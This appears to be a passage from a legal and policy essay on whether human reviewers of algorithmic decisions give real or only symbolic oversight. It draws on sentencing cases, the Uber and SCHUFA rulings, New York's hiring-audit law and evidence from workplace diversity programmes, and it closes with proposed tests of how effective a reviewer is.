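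Counting all errors equally may also be a mistake. A wrong refusal could leave someone unable to pay the rent, while a wrong payment costs the agency some money. If a wrong refusal is five times as harmful, a reviewer who corrects six wrong refusals would do more good than harm even after wrongly granting 29 claims. The agency would have to decide how to weigh the two kinds of error, since the model's accuracy does not show how harmful each one is.

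Organisations could also use the AI's advice more selectively. A simulation in the knee study estimated that hiding the diagnoses most likely to mislead would reduce automation bias by 41.7 per cent, but this was not tested on clinicians. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explores a similar method for medical predictions that may be less accurate for some groups of patients. The method depends on knowing in advance where the AI is weak, so it would not have helped with the fault in Allegheny County, which nobody had noticed.

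An agency that believes its model is more accurate than its reviewer has a sincere reason to discourage overrides, and it may be right. But if it keeps the reviewer only because the law requires one, it has made the role a formality without intending to evade the law.

### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who can do little about errors may still be held responsible for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it, even though the operator had little control over the system.

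One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control to them when the situation was already confusing. Blaming only the pilots leaves out the airline's training and the design of the aircraft. The officials and suppliers made the same kind of argument when they blamed Detroit police officers for a wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match.

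The order in which a person works can also affect how much they are blamed. In an interview with AJMC (2026), a medical trade publication, the researcher Bernstein discussed a study of how jurors judge a radiologist who misses a disease. Jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist read the image only once, after seeing the AI's feedback, than if they read it both before and after. Bernstein recognised that reading twice takes longer. Radiologists often cannot choose between these methods, because the hospital decides how many scans to schedule and when the AI's result appears.

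After a scandal, the benefits agency could use its log to show that a trained person with full authority approved every refusal. This would be accurate, and the reviewer might deserve some blame if they had ignored clear evidence. But the log would not record that a manager at the agency had allowed the reviewer 72 seconds a case.

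## How courts and regulators have treated nominal human review so far

If a claimant sued the invented benefits agency over a wrong refusal, the agency would produce its log. A court could accept the reviewer's name in the log as proof that a person had decided the claim, or it could ask what the reviewer had read and whether reviewers ever change a result. Researchers have measured how often American judges deferred to employers' structures, but nobody has a comparable sample of rulings on AI. The evidence so far consists of a few court decisions, mainly about sentencing, ride-hailing and credit, along with some regulators' guidance and the record of one city's hiring law.

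### Risk scores in sentencing

Courts in Indiana and Wisconsin considered the role of human review in sentencing cases involving risk scores before most of the current oversight laws existed. No statute required anyone to oversee the scoring tools in these cases. The defendants argued that using a risk score at sentencing was unfair, and the courts answered partly by noting that a judge still made the decision.

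Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty in Indiana to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. The probation department assessed him with two questionnaires, one on his risk of reoffending and one on drug and alcohol dependence, and he scored high on both. The trial judge mentioned the scores twice and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended. In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that scores may inform a judge's decision but not replace it, and that a high score is not in itself a reason for a longer sentence.

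The justices reviewed the judge's reasoning and listed grounds for the sentence that did not depend on the scores, such as Malenchik's criminal record and his being on probation when he committed the offence. The judge had also called the risk of reoffending "quite high", but the transcript was garbled there, and the justices could not tell whether the judge was attributing this to the questionnaires. They still concluded that the scores had not been an independent reason for the longer sentence. For later cases, the Indiana Supreme Court chose to "defer to the sound discernment and discretion of trial judges" on how much weight a score deserves.

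Six years later, Wisconsin's highest court considered a less transparent tool. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that rates defendants from one to ten on three kinds of risk. Loomis scored high on all three. The software's developer, Northpointe, treats the calculation as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how it had weighed his answers. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision.

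In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing but set limits for later cases. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must warn the judge, among other things, that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether they rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.

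Requiring judges to give independent reasons is useful because an appeal court can examine those reasons. But in Loomis's case, much of the evidence that the judge had thought independently came from the judge. At a hearing after Loomis challenged his sentence, the judge said that it "would have been exactly the same" without the scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this, although the judge had not seen most of the warnings that the court was now requiring. The judge was probably sincere but may still have been influenced by the scores, like the clinicians in the knee study who sincerely denied that the AI had misled them.

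Other evidence supported the judge. The sentencing transcript covers the crime, Loomis's character and the need to protect the public. Loomis's own lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS.

The justices also relied on judges to correct bad scores in future cases. They noted that Wisconsin's Department of Corrections expects its staff to disagree with a risk score in about 10 per cent of cases, and said they expected judges to use discretion too. But they did not require anyone to count how often judges disagree, or to check whether the judges who do are right. In a separate opinion in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that judges must put "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record. This would help on appeal, but a judge who has been swayed by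 a score can usually find other facts in the file to justify the same sentence.

Some of the Wisconsin limits came from the institutions that use the scores. The Department of Corrections had already warned, in Loomis's report, against using them to decide whether to send someone to prison. The National Center for State Courts, which advises court systems, had published similar principles. Legal endogeneity theory predicts that judges will adopt the regulated profession's idea of proper practice. The judges did so here, but the idea they adopted restricted the use of the scores.

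Both courts came close to deference when they treated the judge's discretion as a safeguard without asking how well it worked. But a trial judge, unlike a nominal reviewer, hears both sides, has the whole file and has full authority over the sentence. Appeal courts also normally give trial judges a lot of freedom in sentencing, with or without a score. They might put much less trust in a benefits reviewer who has 72 seconds for each case.

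### Uber's risk team in Kraków

European data protection authorities addressed nominal review before the GDPR applied. Their joint body, the Article 29 Working Party, adopted guidance in October 2017 and revised it in February 2018. The Working Party asked for "meaningful" involvement and told organisations that they could not avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidance, a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee routinely applies the software's result without influencing it.

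In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber's reviewers had any such influence when the company closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and then two members of a risk team made the final decision. Uber's protocols instructed them to consider other facts as well as the software's information. On paper, this was better than the benefits agency's arrangement, since two people looked at each case and had the authority to decide it.

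EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog, reported that the dispute was mostly about whether the decisions were solely automated, and that Uber said its risk team took them. A lower court accepted Uber's account in 2021. The appeal judges overturned the finding on human involvement, according to the barrister Turner (2023).

The judges looked for evidence of what the team had done. Biber's *Between Humans and Machines* (2024) explains that the messages to drivers were very general and mentioned no specific conduct, and that the court took into account that the team was based in Kraków, Poland. According to the AI Incident Database, the court also noted that Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* (2023) reports that there were no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a fraud warning and before deciding whether to close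 their accounts permanently. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". They ruled that the decisions about three of the drivers were solely automated and broke Article 22.

The judges found that Uber had failed to explain how the team affected the result, not that the team had ignored the files. In the American employment cases, by contrast, the employee usually had to prove what the employer intended. Uber had the records of its own reviews, so it was reasonable to expect the company to produce them. Some of the court's other clues, such as the reviewers' location, are less informative. A reviewer in Kraków could carefully review a London driver's case if they had the right records and could ask the driver for an explanation.

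The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver in person before closing the account, and nobody disputed that. According to BDK Advokati, the court considered the interview enough to make real human intervention plausible. An interview is better evidence than a name in a log, since a driver can point out a mistake that the software missed. But it shows only that someone listened, not that they were willing to change the result. A company that wanted to satisfy the court with as little effort as possible could telephone every suspected driver for five minutes and then close the account anyway.

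In a linked ruling on the same day, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to answer its drivers' requests for information. WageIndicator's *Ola / Drivers* (2023) summarises the same principle, that oversight of the decisions must be meaningful, not just a token act.

The drivers then had to return to court to enforce the appeal ruling. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not given two of them the explanation that ruling required. By then Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* (2023). At €4,000 a day, that is 146 days of non-compliance.

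A larger case is now under way in the Netherlands. In a 2026 collective claim, WIE International alleges that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without any human intervention, and argues that this also violates Article 22. If the court agrees, Uber will not be able to solve the problem with a few interviews, because nobody could discuss the price of every ride with its driver.

### A credit score that decides the loan

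The reviewer may also work for a different company from the one that runs the software. The CJEU (2023), the European Union's highest court, considered this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores and supplies them to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

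If SCHUFA was right that it had not made a decision, nobody had to explain the score to the loan applicant. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The German court that referred the case to the CJEU pointed out this gap.

In December 2023 the judges held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, they said that treating the score as a mere preparatory act would risk circumvention of the rule. They also noted that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Biber recounts that the Advocate General, who advises the court, had described the lender's part in such a process as purely formal.

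The judges therefore considered the score's effect on the result, not just the presence of a loan officer. They did not investigate how any loan officer worked but relied, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. This is normal, since the CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the facts to national courts. But it means the ruling provides a test for nominal review and no example of applying it to disputed facts.

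The test is also hard to apply because a reviewer may agree with a system for good reasons. If 12 of the benefits agency's 400 recommended refusals are wrong, a perfect reviewer would overturn those 12 and uphold the other 388, agreeing with the model 97 per cent of the time. A reviewer who never opened a file would agree 100 per cent of the time. Both follow the model in almost all cases, so a court could not tell them apart without knowing whether the reviewer had overturned the right cases.

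Some earlier European rulings against automated systems address nominal reviewers less directly. In 2020 the Hague District Court stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that flagged people for investigation of possible welfare fraud. According to Biber, the court found a violation of the right to private life because the legislation did not explain how the system worked, and the court did not decide whether Article 22 applied. In 2019 an Italian administrative court ruled on software that had sent thousands of teachers to the wrong posts. It held that such software may play only "a merely auxiliary and instrumental role" in public decisions. An agency could claim to comply by having an official sign each result, so the ruling's effect depends largely on whether later courts examine what the official does.

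### Insurers' algorithms and newer guidance

The American lawsuits over insurers' software are still at an early stage. In the Cigna case, the judge let some claims continue partly because the company's policies promised a doctor's judgement. In a similar case in Minnesota, families of elderly patients allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to stop paying for nursing care too soon, overriding the patients' doctors. UnitedHealth replies that the program is only a guide and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because the insurance documents said that clinical staff or physicians would make the decisions.

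Neither judge accepted that having doctors was enough to answer the lawsuit against the insurer. But neither has yet ruled on what the doctors did, and the claims in both cases depend heavily on what the insurers had promised. An insurer could respond by giving its doctors more time or by removing the promise from its documents. Only a law like California's, which requires a qualified professional to consider the patient's circumstances, would prevent the second response.

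Regulators can ask about working conditions without waiting for a lawsuit. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority opened a public consultation on guidance about meaningful human intervention. It drew attention to practical problems such as time pressure and unclear screens, which can affect even a reviewer with full authority to change a decision. This goes further than the Uber ruling and would give an inspector a reason to object to the benefits agency's 72 seconds. But the guidance will have limited effect unless the authority also checks how reviewers work.

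### How a reviewer can take a system outside a law

The driver whom Uber had interviewed lost the argument about Article 22 and also a claim for information about the automated decision. The appeal court held that the GDPR gives a right to this information only when a decision is solely automated. Metikoš (2023) criticises this reading in a Dutch commentary, *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"). Metikoš points out that an algorithm can have a crucial influence even if a person makes the final decision, and that the people affected would still want an explanation. Austria's data protection authority had taken the wider view in 2020 and granted such a request. Metikoš finds the Dutch court's reading understandable, since the provision is badly drafted, but prefers the Austrian one.

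Under the Dutch reading, a company that adds a reviewer may be able to keep its algorithm secret. The drivers would then struggle to show that the reviewer was nominal, because they would not know what the software had recommended or why.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, shows how such an exemption works in practice. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. But the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

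Suppose an employer's software scores 1,000 applicants. The written hiring policy tells recruiters to give the score, experience and education equal weight. Since the score does not outweigh any other criterion, the law does not seem to cover the tool. But busy recruiters may interview only the 50 applicants with the highest scores. The law would then cover the tool, but an outsider who read only the policy would not know this. The employer would have avoided paying for an audit and publishing the results because its recruiters supposedly had discretion.

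For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for evidence of compliance, as job applicants would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 per cent). The researchers warn that these figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because an employer may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool does not substantially assist or replace discretion, and does not have to publish its reasons. They call this uncertainty "null compliance".

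Employers' freedom to decide whether the law applies to them may also have affected which audits the public saw. The audits divide the rate at which a tool selects people from one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common threshold in American discrimination cases. Perhaps most hiring tools are above that threshold, but an employer with a poor result would also have had an incentive to conclude that its tool was outside the law.

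New York City did little to check whether companies complied with the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department relied mainly on complaints from the public and received two complaints in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

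A city that waits for complaints about hiring tools will probably receive few, because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them. The audit is good evidence of weak enforcement, but like the earlier study, it cannot show how many employers avoided the law through nominal review by recruiters. To find that out, the department would have to ask employers for their tools' scores and compare them with the recruiters' decisions. If nearly all high scorers and almost no one else got interviews, the employer would struggle to claim that the recruiters gave other criteria equal weight.

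The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act close off part of this route. Under the wording quoted earlier, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. Bauer describes the draft more narrowly, as keeping a system high-risk if its reviewer has no real power to reverse the output. Under Bauer's description, but not under the quoted wording, a provider might argue that a reviewer with a working override button changes the classification, even if the reviewer has no time to use it.

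Providers may try to use another exemption in the AI Act. Under Article 6(3), a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgement first. SCHUFA similarly argued that its score was information for lenders to use in their own decisions, and the CJEU rejected the argument because of the score's actual influence. Listed systems that profile people are always high-risk, so the exemption should not help a provider of credit scores. It might help the provider of a tool that summarises claimants' documents, even if a busy reviewer reads only the summary.

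### Whether authorities are deferring

The clearest scrutiny comes from the Uber case in Amsterdam, where judges rejected a review process that had staff, written protocols and final authority. This contradicts a simple version of legal endogeneity. American judges came to trust employers' procedures more as the procedures spread, but in Amsterdam the first court accepted Uber's account and the appeal court rejected it two years later. The test for meaningful review also came from regulators, who published it before the GDPR applied and before companies could settle on their own definition.

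The result may reflect features of this case rather than greater scepticism among European judges in general. The drivers had the support of a union and a campaigning organisation, and American judges were least likely to defer when employees had clout. Uber's privacy statement had described such account closures as automated, and the company produced surprisingly little evidence about its team. If another company kept better records of each review, a court would have to decide whether those records showed that the reviews were good.

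The sentencing cases fit the theory better, since both courts relied on human discretion that they did not measure. But they concerned professional judges and involved no law on human oversight. New York's experience points to a gap in the three-stage measure of reference, relevance and deference. When an employer decides privately that its recruiters have enough discretion to keep a tool outside the law, and the regulator does not ask, no authority ever accepts or rejects that claim. A researcher who counted only written rulings would find no deference.

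The published cases probably also make scrutiny look better than it is. People can sue over a nominal reviewer only if they know that software was involved, have some evidence and can afford to continue. If someone gives up because a log contains a reviewer's name, there is no ruling. The bias could also run the other way, if companies with careful reviewers avoid disputes and only the worst reach court.

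Even the strictest of these authorities set a fairly low standard. The Amsterdam court asked whether Uber's team had contributed more than a symbolic act, not how many false accusations it had caught. A reviewer who reads every file, speaks to every driver and still misses most of the software's mistakes could pass that test. No ruling or guidance described here required an organisation to report what share of the software's mistakes its reviewers caught.

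## When compliance structures change what organisations do

The pessimistic prediction for AI oversight assumes that most compliance structures fail to achieve the law's aims. Some of the best evidence against this comes from American employment, where the theory of legal endogeneity began. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) tested seven programmes that employers had adopted to promote equality. The share of women and black people in management rose after employers introduced some of them.

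### Programmes that changed who became a manager

Kalev and colleagues studied 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. American law requires larger private employers to report each year how many people of each race and sex they employ in nine kinds of job, including management. The researchers combined these reports with a survey in which personnel managers reported when their workplace had adopted each programme. They compared each workplace before and after adoption, allowing for changes that affected all employers in the same year. This prevented a programme from looking effective just because the workplaces that adopted it had always promoted many women.

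Three of the programmes made someone responsible for progress. An affirmative action plan sets yearly goals for employing women and minorities and, under federal rules, puts an officer in charge of them. Some employers appointed full-time diversity staff, and others set up a committee of people from different departments. Diversity training and evaluations of managers' record on diversity aimed to reduce managers' bias. Networking and mentoring programmes aimed to give women and minorities better contacts and advice.

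The table shows how much the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed, on average, after a workplace adopted a programme.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | no clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | no clear change | −7% | no clear change |
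| Diversity evaluations | +6% | no clear change | −8% |
| Networking | +8% | no clear change | −9% |
| Mentoring | no clear change | +24% | no clear change |

Only committees and full-time staff helped all three groups. By 2002, just 19 per cent of the workplaces had a committee and 11 per cent had such staff, while 39 per cent offered diversity training. Much as Edelman's theory would predict, employers were evidently not choosing programmes by their results, though some of the programmes they chose worked.

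The gains were modest. In the average workplace that set up a committee, black women went from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent of managers. The federal reports put junior managers and executives in the same category, so the study cannot show whether any of the gains were in executive jobs.

Evaluations had seemed promising because people in laboratory experiments assign jobs with less bias when they know the experimenters will review their decisions. But in real workplaces, the odds for black men fell. This is a reason to be cautious about any remedy for automation bias that researchers have tested only in a laboratory.

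Edelman and Petterson had found that equal-opportunity offices raised the number of women and minorities only by expanding recruitment. Kalev and colleagues controlled for recruitment programmes and still found that diversity staff made a difference, so such staff probably help in some other way, though the study did not observe how. It gives the example of a task force at the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche, which set up groups to analyse the gap between men and women, recommend remedies and monitor the results.

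Training, evaluations, networking and mentoring each worked better, for at least one group, in workplaces that had also made someone responsible for progress. Perhaps managers soon forget their training unless someone later asks about their department's figures.

Employers chose when to adopt these programmes, so gains attributed to a committee might have had another cause, such as a new chief executive who wanted to promote more women. Kalev and colleagues allowed for events in the two or three years before adoption, such as an impending lawsuit, and repeated the analysis using only employers that adopted a given programme at some point. The results hardly changed, which makes other causes less likely but does not rule out a change of leadership in the same year.

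The AI Act's duties on training and awareness of automation bias resemble diversity training more than a committee. A benefits agency that followed the American evidence would put someone in charge of reducing wrong refusals that get past review, and let that person change the caseload and the screen. This is quite different from making the reviewer answer for every signature, because the affirmative action officer was responsible for the pattern across the company, not for each manager's decision, and could look for causes that no single manager controlled.

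### What outside inspection added

Federal contractors had to do more than other employers. From 1971 the government required them to write affirmative action plans. Under its rules, the officer in charge "must have the authority, resources, support of and access to top management" to carry out the plan. The AI Act has a very similar requirement for overseers.

Becoming a contractor did not by itself increase diversity among managers, and many contractors failed to write a plan or keep it up to date. But federal officials checked the practices of about a third of the contractors in the sample through compliance reviews. After a review, the odds of being a manager rose by about 8 per cent each for white women and black men, with no clear change for black women.

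Diversity training also had different effects at contractors than at other employers. At other employers, the odds fell by about 9 per cent for white women and 11 per cent for black women after training began. At contractors, they rose by about 11 per cent for white women and 9 per cent for black men. Kalev and colleagues suggest that firms take a programme more seriously when regulators may examine it, and that contractors usually have someone responsible for compliance.

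Environmental law offers similar evidence. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had committed to regulating themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators closely monitored both them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through.

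Surveillance helped while threats did not, possibly because regular inspection of a whole industry reassures careful managers that competitors are not saving money by ignoring the rules. A company that makes a commitment under threat from a regulator may only want the threat to go away.

Companies that volunteer without a threat may also have been more willing to comply from the start, so the study is better evidence about which companies will keep a commitment than about how to change an unwilling one. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement. By the same reasoning, an agency that has ignored complaints about wrong refusals for years is a poor choice to measure its own catch rate without outside checks.

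### A promise that a regulator enforced

An organisation may adopt a structure mainly for appearance and later find itself bound by it. In the late 1990s, no general federal law required American online shops to publish a privacy policy, but many published one to reassure customers. Toysmart, the shop whose privacy seal Waldman discusses, promised never to share customers' personal information with a third party. When the business failed in 2000, it tried to sell its customer list. The FTC sued to stop the sale because selling the list would break the promise. Disney, which owned most of the company, eventually paid to have the list destroyed.

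The promise had probably placed very little burden on Toysmart until then, but it was specific enough for a regulator to enforce. Cigna's promise of a doctor's judgement also gave patients a reason to sue. If the benefits agency states in its policy that a reviewer reads the claimant's documents before every refusal, an inspector can check whether this is true. A promise of "appropriate human involvement" is much harder to check, and a cautious lawyer may recommend it for that reason.

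### What the effective structures had in common

In *Structure, Agency, and Working Law*, Albiston asks when symbolic structures might be effective and whether legal reforms can limit endogeneity. The employment and clean-air studies partly answer the first question.

Making someone accountable for a result, and not only for following a procedure, seems to help. An officer who has to explain each year why the company still has few women managers has a reason to look for the cause. The goal need not be realistic. Kalev and colleagues cite an earlier study of 3,091 federal contractors in which hiring goals had a positive effect even though almost no employer reached them. Krieger and colleagues are pessimistic about most compliance structures, but they make an exception for those with tangible goals that the organisation has to answer for, such as hiring targets agreed with a federal regulator.

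Accountability of this kind requires a measurable result. In *Let's Talk* (2019), Krawiec argues that three of the factors Edelman linked to symbolic compliance are especially important in financial regulation: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries such as lawyers who interpret the rules. A bank's good and bad risk controls can look the same for years because the large losses they should prevent are rare. AI oversight already has the ambiguous law and the intermediaries. But unlike the bank, the benefits agency could find out within weeks how well its reviewer works, because the model makes mistakes every day.

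Both studies support outside inspection. But Kalev and colleagues found no evidence that the programmes worked less well after 1980, when the Reagan administration reduced enforcement. A structure that already works may therefore keep working when inspection weakens.

There is less direct evidence that staff need authority. Kalev and colleagues recorded whether a workplace had diversity staff but not how much power they had. The federal rule was based on the assumption that authority matters, and Bamberger and Mulligan's findings on influential privacy officers suggest that it does, but neither study compared similar staff with and without authority.

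*Political Economy and Working Law* argues that market priorities and conventional legal thinking block legal reforms that would stop judges from deferring.

### A law that requires effective oversight

Title VII did not require employers to have a complaint procedure or an equal-opportunity office, so a judge could take either as a sign of good intentions. Under the AI Act, an organisation that appoints a reviewer for a high-risk system has only begun to comply. An authority can also cite the Act's word "effectively" when it examines how well the oversight works. These differences make symbolic compliance somewhat less likely than it was under Title VII.

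But the rules for federal contractors also required a structure, and an officer with authority to make it work. Contractors made no clear progress merely by becoming subject to those rules, so a demanding text is probably not enough without inspection. The word "effectively" also applies to the provider's design, not to the share of errors the deployer catches. Lawton found that lower courts accepted very little as "reasonable care" in harassment cases, and authorities could accept equally little as effective.

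### Errors that someone can count

A second team can usually establish whether a refusal of benefits was wrong, whereas judges could not observe an employer's intent. This makes symbolic compliance less likely, since an agency whose reviewers caught only 10 per cent of wrong refusals would struggle to defend that record by pointing to its training certificates.

However, employers also had results that someone could count. The federal government had yearly figures on the workforces of large private employers throughout the decades in which judges became more deferential. Those figures were only an indirect sign of discrimination, while a catch rate is much closer to what an oversight mandate is meant to achieve. But an employer can count the women it employs from its payroll, while an agency has no such record of its catch rate. To measure it, someone has to decide a sample of cases again,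 and none of the five laws compared earlier requires this.

Many decisions that AI systems support also have no agreed right answer. Two good recruiters may prefer different candidates, and the employer never learns how the rejected ones would have performed. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. For these decisions, the difference does not affect how likely symbolic compliance is.

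### Logs of what reviewers did

When a personnel manager settled a complaint in a private conversation, outsiders had little to examine. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the logs include review times, they can quickly expose a nominal reviewer. An authority could ask 50 agencies for a month of logs and compare how long reviewers spent on each case. It could then monitor an organisation and others like it at the same time with little effort, which is the kind of surveillance that Short and Toffel found helpful.

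But a log can also make an organisation look compliant when it is not. The benefits agency's log does not show whether the reviewer opened the claimant's payslips. If the agency expected officials to check review times, it could disable the "confirm" button for the first minute of each case, and the reviewer could spend that minute answering email. If a claimant learns of a mistake a year later, the agency may already have deleted the record.

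Logs make symbolic compliance less likely if they record what the reviewer looked at and someone outside the organisation examines them. Logs alone make it neither more nor less likely.

### Regulators who can act before harm

American judges usually ruled after an employee had lost a job or promotion, and mainly on the points the two sides raised. European authorities can investigate a high-risk system before anyone complains, although they do not approve most systems in advance.

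Kalev and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison between inspections and lawsuits. The odds that a workplace's managers were white women rose by about 15 per cent after a discrimination lawsuit and by 8 per cent after a compliance review. For black women, the odds rose by about 4 per cent after a lawsuit and did not clearly change after a review. For black men, they rose by about 3 per cent after a lawsuit and 8 per cent after a review. Lawsuits seem to have changed employers' behaviour even while judges were becoming more deferential. The AI Act gives individuals no claim for damages, so Europe may gain from inspections but lose some of the pressure that lawsuits create.

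An official who acts before harm occurs also has no injured person to explain what went wrong, and may have little to examine except the organisation's own documents. The FTC was in roughly this position while PwC was approving Facebook's privacy programme. Early inspection makes symbolic compliance less likely if officials test reviewers or trace real cases. If they only check documents, it could make symbolic compliance more likely, because the organisation could cite official approval of a process that does not work. The Act's duties for employment, credit and benefits do not apply until December 2027, so it is too early to know which kind of inspection officials will usually carry out.

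### The cost of careful review

Symbolic compliance is more likely for AI oversight than it was for some employment programmes because proper oversight costs more. Kalev and colleagues point out that an employer can set up a diversity committee without hiring staff or expensive consultants. A complaint procedure deals only with the employees who use it, whereas a human oversight mandate can apply to every decision a system supports.

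If the benefits agency allowed ten minutes for each of its 400 refusals, review would take almost 67 hours a day. The agency would need nine full-time reviewers instead of one, which could cancel much of the saving that led it to buy the model. If the law allowed, it could reduce the cost by reviewing only the refusals where the model's confidence is lowest or a mistake would do most harm. It would still have to check a sample of the others to estimate how many mistakes it was missing.

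## How to test whether oversight works

An inspector could judge the invented benefits agency's review by reading its documents, which might take a morning, or by measuring how many errors its reviewer catches, which might take months. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a position paper by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes a range of tests between these two. The least demanding are checklists that turn the AI Act's wording into items an auditor can tick. The most demanding are studies in which people oversee a system for a set time while researchers count how many of its wrong outputs they detect and correct.

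### From checklists to measured performance

A checklist might cover whether the reviewer has had training and been told about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. An auditor can apply the same list to a bank and a hospital in a few hours, and an organisation whose reviewers have no way to override the system will fail it. But a reviewer who catches only 10 per cent of errors could pass on every item. Langer, Lazar and Baum also doubt that anyone could write a complete list, since it might have to cover reviewers' skills, the length of their shifts and much else. They warn that without a concrete standard, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best one possible.

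More specific questions are harder to answer by ticking a box. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests asking employers how the system alerts overseers when an override would be appropriate, and whether more than one person oversees each case. An employer could still answer by merely describing its procedure, but writing the description may reveal a fault. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues tried a template for documenting oversight in four fields. In the hiring example, it revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave problems to the other.

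Measuring performance requires people who can design a study and interpret the results. The results may not apply to another system, another team or the next version of the software, so the agency would have to decide how often to repeat the test. Existing research is of limited help because most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, according to Dhanorkar and colleagues.

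Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists with performance measurement, for example by measuring performance when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money, but a reviewer who oversees in name only and has complete paperwork would clearly pass the checklist, and so wouldn't be measured. An inspector would find more of these reviewers by measuring some organisations chosen at random, as well as those whose mistakes do the most harm.

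The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload for each shift, regular tests of how well staff decide without the system, and performance indicators such as the error detection rate. The EDPS describes the checklist as a tool for self-assessment, not a formal test of compliance. An institution can tick the item on performance indicators once it has defined them, even if its error detection rate is low.

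### Signs of an effective reviewer

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. For each condition, the table gives a sign that an inspector could look for in the benefits agency.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | A sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects | Claimants receive the money after the reviewer overrides a refusal |
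| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the case, the risk and what to do about it | Using only the usual screen and files, the reviewer can find a known error and explain it |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | The reviewer catches about as many known errors in the last hour of a shift as in the first |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risks that the review is meant to reduce | The reviewer catches errors that save the agency money and errors that cost it money at similar rates |

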